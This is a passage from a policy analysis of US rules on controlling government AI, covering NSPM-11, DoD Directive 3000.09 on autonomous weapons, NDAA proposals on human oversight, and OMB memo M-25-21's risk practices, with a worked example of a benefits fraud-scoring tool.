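| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained, responsible staff | No specific rule |
| Nuclear weapons | A human stays in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions | General references to the chain of command |
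| Immigration status | AI may not make the final determination | No specific rule |
| Before use | Written risk assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, independent evaluation | "Rigorous" testing, with the methods to follow |
| Operators | Training on the specific system and its failure modes, steps against overreliance, a channel for reporting unsafe use | A general training curriculum |
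| Records | Yearly inventory of high-impact AI; public yearly count of waivers | Reporting requirements to follow |

The largest loss for controllability is in the rows on testing and operators. The framework barred agencies from using a high-impact system if realistic tests failed to confirm that it worked as intended and that its risks were under control. It also required regular monitoring, periodic human review, and clear human accountability for AI-based decisions. An inspector could have checked the traveler-ranking system against these requirements and noted which steps the agency had skipped, but the public text of NSPM-11 contains much less to check against.

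The framework was looser than it appears in the table. Several prohibitions covered only "unlawful" conduct and so added little to existing law, and many practices applied only "as appropriate". A chief AI officer could waive any minimum practice for a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably impede critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to report the waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. That figure is not comparable to NSPM-11's 30 days, because the framework's waivers exempted an AI system from a safeguard, while NSPM-11's let a company keep its contract.

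NSM-25 had also ordered department heads to issue their own guidance on AI in national security systems. NSPM-11 does not make clear whether this counts as "associated guidance". If it does, it lapsed on 5 June 2026, and agencies may have had little in its place until the new policy arrived. If not, it stays in force until each agency head revises it. Some of the old safeguards could return through the governance policy, because that policy must stay consistent with the civilian rules.

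### The case for speed and the critics' reply

The White House argues that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" and that competitors meanwhile fielded AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It wants to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. This concern deserves weight because AI models improve within months, and a slow approval process can leave an analyst with an old model that makes mistakes the new one would not. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* defends the memorandum on similar grounds, as reframing security around "operational effectiveness rather than compliance". Nguyen also reads the memorandum as requiring both safety and speed, rather than trading safety for speed.

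The administration's specific charges against NSM-25 are weaker. In its fact sheet on NSPM-11, the White House says the old memorandum burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. Under the framework, chief AI officers were to "promote equity and inclusion" in their governance bodies, which may be what the White House means by "ideological mandates". But the White House of 2024 had ordered officials to recommend simpler procurement, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete and the government could draw on a wide range of AI systems. NSM-25 did not direct agencies to depend on single vendors, though they may have come to do so anyway.

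Critics doubt that the remaining safeguards will constrain anyone. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writes that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of War about the risks of quickly rewriting the weapons directive. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened test and evaluation or limited the judgment of commanders and operators.

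Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, takes a position between these. He finds "more continuity than change" in the policy and approves of its emphasis on accountable commanders, but he questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

I think Horowitz is right about the aims but understates how much procedure has been removed. The need for speed also justifies some deletions better than others. An independent evaluation can delay a deployment by weeks, so dropping it involves a trade-off. But publishing the number of waivers once a year delays nothing, and without that number outsiders have a harder time judging whether the critics are right.

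### Money and enforcement

The general provisions in Section 7 qualify every duty in the memorandum. NSPM-11 creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that loses its contract cannot sue on the ground that the memorandum entitled it to a waiver. The company can still challenge the termination under its contract, procurement law or the Constitution, because the memorandum orders termination only as far as the law permits. The 2024 White House framework had the same disclaimer, so outsiders lost no right to sue when the president rescinded it.

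That leaves enforcement to the executive branch. The president can dismiss most of the officials involved, and his advisers receive the waiver reports and review the strategy and test methods. NSPM-12 also makes OMB's director responsible for overseeing compliance with policies for national security systems at civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. NSPM-11 sets no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline or fields a system that nobody can correct.

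Implementation is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies can spend only what Congress has provided. The White House repeats this condition for the test range and for the best practices that agencies must develop. Some of the work, such as rewriting a policy, is cheap, but test facilities and staff to monitor systems around the clock cost more. An agency head without the money for them could cite this clause.

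Congress could make the duties firmer by writing them into law. Nguyen urges it to include the memorandum's assurance and accountability mechanisms in the annual defense and intelligence bills, and to fund independent evaluation. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass them. The House committee's version, approved on the day Trump signed NSPM-11, was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

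## What must operators of autonomous weapons be able to do?

NSPM-11 defines controllability in one sentence, but the U.S. Department of Defense has had detailed rules for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and applies throughout the department to both lethal and non-lethal force. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

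The directive does not ban weapons that attack on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that news reports of a US ban are wrong, and that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any such weapons.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, however advanced the software is. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to the common phrases human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised)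 and "out of the loop" (fully autonomous).

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone to destroy armored vehicles behind enemy lines, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In one design, the operator marks a column of tanks on a screen and the drone homes in on it. This drone is semi-autonomous, even though software steers it and times the strike, because the operator chose a particular formation, which counts as a "specific target group". In another design, the operator draws a box on a map and instructs the drone to attack any tank of a certain model inside it. The U.S. Department of Defense treats a tank model as a general class, so the drone is selecting the targets and is autonomous. Adding a video link and an abort button would make it operator-supervised but still autonomous.

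A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, identify and rank potential targets and bring them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator controls the decision to select. An operator who accepts the software's first suggestion fifty times in an hour has still formally selected fifty targets. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

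The directive excludes some systems, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion probably covers much of the software that recommends targets to a headquarters, unless that software is part of a weapon.

### Judgment without approving every strike

The Pentagon has never specified what level of human judgment is "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" and allows the level to differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment over the use of force means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a decision that its use will be lawful and careful. It does not require manual control of the weapon.

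For the drone with the map box, a commander exercises this judgment before launch, and nobody approves individual strikes afterward. She chooses the area, the hours and the type of vehicle, and she should know whether farmers or refugees use the roads.

There are practical reasons for such a rule. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have seconds to respond, and a drone that needed approval for each attack would be unable to attack once the enemy jammed its radio. The Congressional Research Service identifies the ability to operate without reliable communications as the main expected benefit of these weapons.

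But a judgment made before launch can go out of date, as when a commander approves the box at six in the morning and a convoy of evacuees enters it at eight. To limit this risk, the directive requires a system to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone cannot get that input, so it must end the attack.

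The protection this gives the convoy depends on the size of the area and the length of the mission, and the directive sets no maximum for either. A square kilometer for twenty minutes and a whole valley for a day could both match a commander's intentions. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase about appropriate judgment has lacked a clear definition. This flexibility lets one rule cover both missile defense and attack drones, but leaves an inspector little to measure.

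### Understanding the weapon and stopping it

The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and "provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the underlying technology and data sources.

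The military services must certify that operators know the system's capabilities and the tactics for using it. They must also periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it. For instance, an operator of the tank-hunting drone would need to know that it confuses tanks with excavators at dusk.

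These rules fill some of the gaps in NSPM-11's definition of controllability. They specify who must understand the weapon, and they set a rough time limit for operator-supervised weapons, since the operator must be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. But the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. The 2023 version also repeats the Pentagon's 2020 principle on deactivating systems that misbehave, but a drone that aborts its own mission when it leaves its permitted area could arguably satisfy that principle without human action. Operators must have a way to switch functions on and off, but this does not guarantee that they can always recall a drone in flight.

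The directive also accepts some mistakes. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including excessive collateral damage. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition of failure adds that this does not mean minimizing risk "by never engaging targets". That is a reasonable position for a military, but the directive does not quantify "acceptable". It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

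### Testing, including a test of correction

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through hardware and software checks and realistic trials, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it. Testers have to assume that the enemy will adapt, and look for unexpected behavior. The trials include repeated cyber tests.

The directive requires testers to show, before the system is fielded, that they can reprogram it quickly enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" that appear later. If the drone attacks an excavator in its first week of use, the Army should already know that it can retrain the recognition software and send the update to every drone. Like NSPM-11, the directive sets no time limit for the correction.

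Changes made to a weapon after its first operational trials lead to more tests, because an update that stops it from attacking excavators might also weaken a safety feature. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require separate tests of each new "operating state", and a large enough change may mean testing the whole system again. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what could cause such a change, so a drone that kept learning in the field would be hard to keep within these rules.

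### The route to approval

Under the process the U.S. Department of Defense set out in 2023, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, in addition to the ordinary reviews for buying weapons. The table shows how this process applies to the drone with the map box.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Secretary of the Army | Support the drone only if it is feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive; submit it for review |
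| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Verify that the design allows human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets; check the test plans and a preliminary legal review; approve |
| Development and testing | The Army, with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approving operational test plans for major or designated programs | Test the drone, prepare doctrine, train operators and certify their training |
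| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Verify the test results, the interface, the training, a full legal review and a plan for monitoring the drone in use; approve |
| In use | Combatant commander | Use the drone as its designers, testers and approvers intended |

Every official listed in an approval row must agree. A working group advises them, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. The General Counsel coordinates on the legal reviews, which must address the law of war.

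The Army cannot avoid the second approval by calling the drones prototypes. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, so sending a hundred prototypes to an active front would count as fielding. If the Army later wanted the drone to hunt air-defense trucks in a city, the new targets and surroundings would probably differ enough from the approved ones to require both reviews again.

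Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, in a sudden or massed attack;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

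Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on design, testing and legal review. But the exemptions give the Army a reason to choose the drone on which an operator marks the column of tanks, because that version needs neither of the senior approvals. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that purchasing guidance requires a written record of any claim to an exemption. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

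In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only this review, so the test rules still apply, and the clause sets no expiry date. In wartime, a single official could therefore approve a weapon that would otherwise need two rounds of agreement.

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Congressional Research Service lists three such laws. Under the defense act for fiscal 2024, the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of every waiver. These laws let the committees ask questions, but they don't stop the Pentagon from weakening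 the directive or waiving the review.

### The rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered

No revised directive had appeared publicly by 2 December 2026, about three months after the 3 September deadline. The 2023 text still applies unless the department has reissued the directive without publishing it. The notice that the 2024 law requires goes to the committees, so the lack of a public notice is only weak evidence that the directive hasn't changed.

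The letter on the rewrite from Senator Gallego's office (2026) put six questions to the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, and asked for answers by 26 June. Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wanted to know:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by software that recommends targets;
- whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine US access to allied territory;
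- how it was balancing fast adoption against enemy manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm;
- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries;
- whether and how often it briefed allies about such weapons on their territory;
- who was responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for this.

The second and third questions contain an argument that debates about human control often miss: a safeguard that slows fielding could also protect the military's freedom to operate. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded drone into killing villagers near a US base, and the host government might then close the base. Gallego's concern about target recommendations also extends to software that the current directive may not cover. None of the six questions is directly about whether an operator could halt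 a weapon after launch, though the letter does include a warning against curtailing the judgment of commanders and operators.

### The dispute over definitions

A rewrite of the directive could change which weapons it covers by redefining "autonomous", even if its safeguards stayed the same. Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul, and describes a basic lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. There is no agreed international definition either, according to the Congressional Research Service, although countries have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

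One proposal in Congress would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. In the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff defines it as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, while the directive uses "select and engage". Under the directive, a drone that recognizes tanks on camera and waits for its operator to choose one is semi-autonomous, because software is expressly allowed to identify potential targets. Read literally, the "or" in Schiff's definition would make the same drone autonomous, because it can identify targets by itself.

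The wider definition would cover an operator who accepts fifty suggestions an hour, since in practice the software has done much of the choosing. But it might also cover many guided weapons that militaries have used for years. If all of them needed senior review, the reviewers would have less time for the dangerous cases. The directive's definition is easier to administer but depends heavily on the operator making a real choice. A narrower change would keep "select and engage" and specify what an operator must know, and how much time she must have, before her click counts as selecting a target.

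### What the Senate committee proposed in June

In June 2026 the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee added its own rules to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. In *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), section 1647 covers acquiring autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

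The text also includes much of Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment in the use of force, *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping lethal force under human authority. The committee's draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It then lists what this requires. The table compares the Arms Control Association's summary of that list with the 2023 directive.

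| What people must be able to do | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise | Only for weapons classed as operator-supervised | Systems must allow supervision by human operators |
| Stop an attack | Clear procedures for deactivating functions; a weapon that cannot keep within its limits must stop or ask | A method for intervention or termination |
| Take over by hand | No general requirement | Fail-safes that enable manual control |
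| See what the weapon is doing | Feedback on the system's status | Adequate monitoring data |
| Find out why it chose a target | Technology and data that staff can audit and explain | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Learn from failures | Monitoring and data collection after fielding | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |

The fifth row may be the most useful in practice. If the drone destroys an excavator, investigators with a record of what its camera saw and how its software classified the object can find the fault instead of guessing. The repository would let the Navy learn from a near miss in the Army, which matters because the services may use similar software.

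The rows on supervision and manual control would be harder to apply to the drone with the map box, since no one can supervise or steer it while the enemy is jamming its radio. The Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would allow an exemption for a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary had reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defense committees, and the exemption would fail if any of them objected within 30 days. The test is demanding and, in principle, sensible, because it compares the unsupervised weapon with what the military would otherwise use. However, the committee veto is legally doubtful, since the Supreme Court struck down a veto by one house of Congress in 1983.

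The Coons-Reed bill would also change the review. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would do both verifications, consulting the Vice Chairman before fielding, and the policy and acquisition chiefs would no longer have a vote. A verification would last three years, whereas approval under the directive lasts until somebody changes the weapon substantially. Weapons that the Pentagon had approved or exempted under earlier rules would need a fresh review. The bill also sets two "levels of human judgment", defined by how much harm a failure could cause. The definitions do not specify what a person must do at either level, so "appropriate" would remain largely as vague as it is now.

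Both the Coons-Reed bill and the committee's text would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's version would write the existing review into law, prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and give the Pentagon's testing office a central role. It leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

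### The House version and the December text

The House committee's bill leaves more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. The president had already ordered the Pentagon to update it, so the bill would add a statutory duty and a list of topics but resolve few of the issues itself. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, an earlier subcommittee draft, did include a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The two chambers therefore started closer together on learning from failures than on supervision.

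In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco criticizes the House draft for failing to strengthen requirements for human oversight and control. Rocco's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, lobbies for such rules and prefers the Senate's approach. One argument for the House approach is that a directive is easier to revise when the technology changes, while detailed rules in a statute could outlast the weapons they were written for. But a deputy secretary could also remove a safeguard from a directive without a vote, and that risk was immediate in June 2026, with a rewrite due in three months.

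The Senate bill stalled before the full chamber debated it. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a vote of 50 to 46 on 14 July to end debate on taking up the bill, ten short of the sixty required. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. Negotiators worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The House version from the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and another on standards for autonomous defenses against small drones.

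Neither heading shows what an operator must be able to do, and the Senate committee's short announcement does not mention supervision, fail-safes or the incident repository. It is therefore unconfirmed whether sections 1647 and 1653 survived the negotiations, so their contents are best treated as a proposal. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) also indicates that some issues were unsettled. On 8 December the measure was still a bill, awaiting final votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

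## What must US civilian agencies do before and during use?

Civilian agencies have more specific instructions than NSPM-11 gives to the national security agencies. Most are in M-25-21, a memo that OMB director Russell Vought sent to all executive departments and agencies on 3 April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Vought (2025) tells agencies to adopt AI faster and requires seven minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI. These practices include monitoring and correcting a system, though he doesn't use the word "controllability".

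The memo applies to independent regulators, which Executive Order 13960 left out, and to Pentagon AI that is not part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to comply.

M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memo, M-24-10, and kept much of its structure in what the Federation of American Scientists calls a "more flexible, agency-driven model". No later memo seems to have replaced M-25-21. The White House list of OMB memos shows no amendment up to 24 June 2026, and the government's personnel office still treated it as the controlling text in late August. A later purchasing memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), refers agencies back to M-25-21's requirements.

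### Which AI is high-impact, and who decides

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of several interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to jobs, housing, credit and critical government services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure.

"Principal basis" is hard to apply because Vought doesn't define it. He says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a human in the process doesn't by itself exempt it. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being high-impact if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Software that sorts a benefits office's mail is probably not high-impact, but software that recommends refusals is harder to classify, because one caseworker may study each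 file while another accepts every recommendation.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use, including medical diagnosis, traffic control, immigration risk assessments, federal hiring and decisions on benefits. An agency can rebut this presumption, but an "appropriate agency official" must notify the chief AI officer in writing that the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of this determination with its justification. The chief AI officer must give OMB the determination on request, but OMB doesn't have to approve it.

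Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who may also hold another post, such as chief information officer, but must have significant expertise in AI. This officer sets up the process for classifying uses, keeps the agency's inventory of them, oversees compliance and can reclassify a use as high-impact at any time. The officer must also promote AI within the agency. Combining oversight and promotion puts decisions with someone who understands the systems, but an officer judged by how much AI the agency adopts has a reason to accept that a use is not high-impact. At large agencies, a board chaired at deputy secretary level, which includes representatives of the privacy and civil rights offices, provides some balance.

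For an individual system, agencies must let trained officials accept the risk "at the lowest appropriate level". OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the results of the program that uses the AI. Such an official knows how a mistake would harm the program, but may also be very eager to use the tool.

### The seven minimum practices

The table summarizes the practices and their qualifiers. The last column shows which half of controllability, as NSPM-11 uses the term, each practice provides.

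| Practice | Main duty | Qualifier | Half of controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Prepare tests and plans for reducing risk that reflect expected real-world outcomes | None | Monitoring, in advance |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, effects on rights, costs, an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Updates "as appropriate" | Monitoring, in advance |
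| Continuing monitoring | Test the system and have people review it for harm; reduce any harm found | Tests and reviews "where feasible"; traceability "where possible" | Mostly monitoring |
| Operator training | Train and assess operators on the specific system | Frequency "as determined by the agency" | Both |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" | Correcting |
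| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" | Correcting |
| User feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they report | "Where appropriate" | Monitoring |

Most of the qualifiers apply to duties during use. An agency must test a high-impact system and assess its impact before deployment, but it can argue that a fail-safe wasn't practicable or an appeal wasn't appropriate. This especially weakens the part of controllability that involves correcting errors.

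An agency must test an AI system even if the vendor keeps its model secret. If the agency lacks access to the code, model or data, Vought requires it to use another method, such as querying the system and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. He doesn't set a pass mark.

The independent reviewer of an impact assessment works within the agency but must not have taken part in developing the system. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments, and the agency must keep them with the assessment. The reviewer can't veto the system, but if the official ignores a warning, the agency will have a record that the official received it.

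Agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment (such as a vendor's update), and changes in the data or the setting. OMB doesn't say how often agencies must check.

A fail-safe is a feature that limits the damage when something goes wrong, such as a control that stops the system automatically. The qualifier "when practicable" may be there because some systems have to act faster than a person can. OMB gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and can't wait for human approval. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. The words "consistent with existing agency practices" are harder to justify, because an agency that has never built fail-safes could cite its existing practices as a reason not to build them.

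Appeals correct one decision at a time and usually depend on the affected person noticing the mistake. An agency may extend an existing appeals process to cover AI. That is cheaper than setting up a new one and easier for claimants to find, but the reviewers may know little about how the system produced its output.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place for their high-impact AI. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This covers only the AI, not the computer system around it, so a benefits office could turn off an automated score and keep its case files running. Vought's memo also requires agencies to have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that isn't performing at an appropriate level, and to stop using it if they can't properly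 reduce the risk. This duty to stop is the strongest correcting power in the memo, and it isn't qualified by "when practicable".

The deadline led some agencies to withdraw systems. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of federal standards.

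Other agencies reclassified tools instead. The Department of Energy changed its listing of two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may have been right, because a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about somebody's rights, but reclassifying a tool also takes less work than meeting the duties that come with a high-impact listing.

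A waiver lets an agency keep using high-impact AI without following one or more of the practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system and its context, that following the practice "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this responsibility. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the supporting evidence, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB also asks agencies for information on their waivers, and M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each one.

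Agencies had barely used waivers by April 2026, and most didn't mention them in their inventories. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that draws lessons from document searches. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, even though the department classified the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. Because an agency can avoid the requirements by classifying a tool this way, it has little reason to ask for a waiver that it must justify to OMB and renew each year.

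Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable", and people who may deal with the AI should be able to opt out "when possible". OMB doesn't limit how long a pilot can last or how many people it can affect, so one could affect thousands of claimants before anyone had to decide whether it qualified as a pilot.

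The Department of Homeland Security goes further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its own AI directive, which took effect in September 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). This includes the directive's bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the waivers have no expiry date, no independent review and no notice to Congress or the public. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center notes that waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but doubts that this will restrain a determined official.

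That condition should at least prevent the officer from using the directive to avoid M-25-21's limits on waivers. It protects the bans less, because M-25-21 itself has no list of prohibited uses.

### Ranking benefit claims for fraud review

Suppose the disability benefits agency buys a tool that gives each new claim a fraud score. The agency receives 100,000 claims a year. It sends the 2,000 with the highest scores to investigators and holds payment while they check.

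The fraud unit first has to classify the tool. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services". The score also determines whose payment the agency holds, and a held payment significantly affects someone living on benefits. The tool is therefore high-impact, and the chief AI officer adds it to the agency's central list.

The agency then tests it on last year's closed claims, of which investigators found 1,000 to be fraudulent. The 2,000 claims with the highest scores include 500 of the fraudulent ones, 25 times as many as the roughly 20 that a random selection of the same size would have included. The tool would also have delayed payment to 1,500 honest people, or three out of every four it flagged. M-25-21 does not specify whether that is acceptable, so the official who signs the impact assessment has to decide.

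The independent reviewer notices that the tool treats a shared address as a sign of organized fraud, even though many disabled people share an address because they live in group homes. She records the problem, and the official agrees to deploy the tool only after the vendor makes an exception for registered homes.

Once the tool is in use, the agency trains investigators on the tool's known mistakes and checks every month which kinds of claimants the tool flags. The agency also investigates a random sample of low-scoring claims, because otherwise it would not learn what the tool misses. As a fail-safe, the payment system releases any held payment that no investigator has opened within ten days. Claimants can report problems through a form.

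The appeals process needs more work because, although the agency already hears appeals against refusals, a claimant whose payment is on hold hasn't been refused yet. Vought requires a chance to appeal "any negative impacts" of AI-enabled decisions, "when appropriate", so the agency should let claimants challenge the hold itself. Under a narrow reading, they would have to wait for a refusal before they could object.

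In the seventh month, the vendor updates the model, and the exception for group homes stops working. The monthly check shows that flags on group home residents have tripled. The agency asks for a repair, but the vendor needs several weeks, and the impact assessment no longer describes the tool in use. The agency can't show that it has the risk under control, so it has to stop using the score.

To stop safely, the agency turns off the scoring, releases the payments it held on the score alone and returns investigators to their earlier method of choosing claims. Reopening refusals that followed the faulty flags would also be sensible, but M-25-21 doesn't expressly require an agency to search for past victims when it shuts a system down, so those claimants may have to appeal individually.

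If the earlier method was a checklist written by staff, the memo doesn't apply to it, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. A checklist that treated shared addresses as suspicious could harm the same residents, but the agency wouldn't have to follow any of the seven practices.

### The same tool, classified as not high-impact

Now suppose the head of the fraud unit reaches a different conclusion at the start. He writes to the chief AI officer that the score only ranks files, that an investigator reads each one, and that no claimant loses benefits because of the score. The chief AI officer accepts this.

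The seven minimum practices then no longer apply. M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to run the test that revealed the 1,500 honest claimants, or to appoint the reviewer who noticed the group homes. The monthly checks, the training, the fail-safe and the appeal against a hold become optional. The shutdown is also optional, because the duty to discontinue applies only to high-impact uses. The agency doesn't need a waiver to skip the practices.

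The agency must still list the tool in its annual inventory, publish a summary of the determination, and follow privacy law, the benefits statute and the ordinary rules on information security. The principles of Executive Order 13960 on testing and deactivation also apply. These remaining duties are much less detailed. A claimant whose payment was late would probably never find the published summary.

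The fraud unit's argument depends on which decision the unit considers. The score may not be the principal basis for refusing a claim, but it is the principal basis for investigating it and holding the payment, and OMB's definition covers "decisions or actions". OMB's list also names fraud detection separately from "adjudication of penalties in the context of government benefits", which suggests that detection counts even before anyone is penalized. High-impact is the better classification, but no official outside the agency has to agree with the agency's classification before the tool goes into use.

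### How the personnel office classifies AI in hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has published a detailed argument for classifying many tools as not high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) was sent to agency heads on 27 August and was meant to speed up hiring. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* reports an average time to hire of 87 days, against a target of 80, and describes agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

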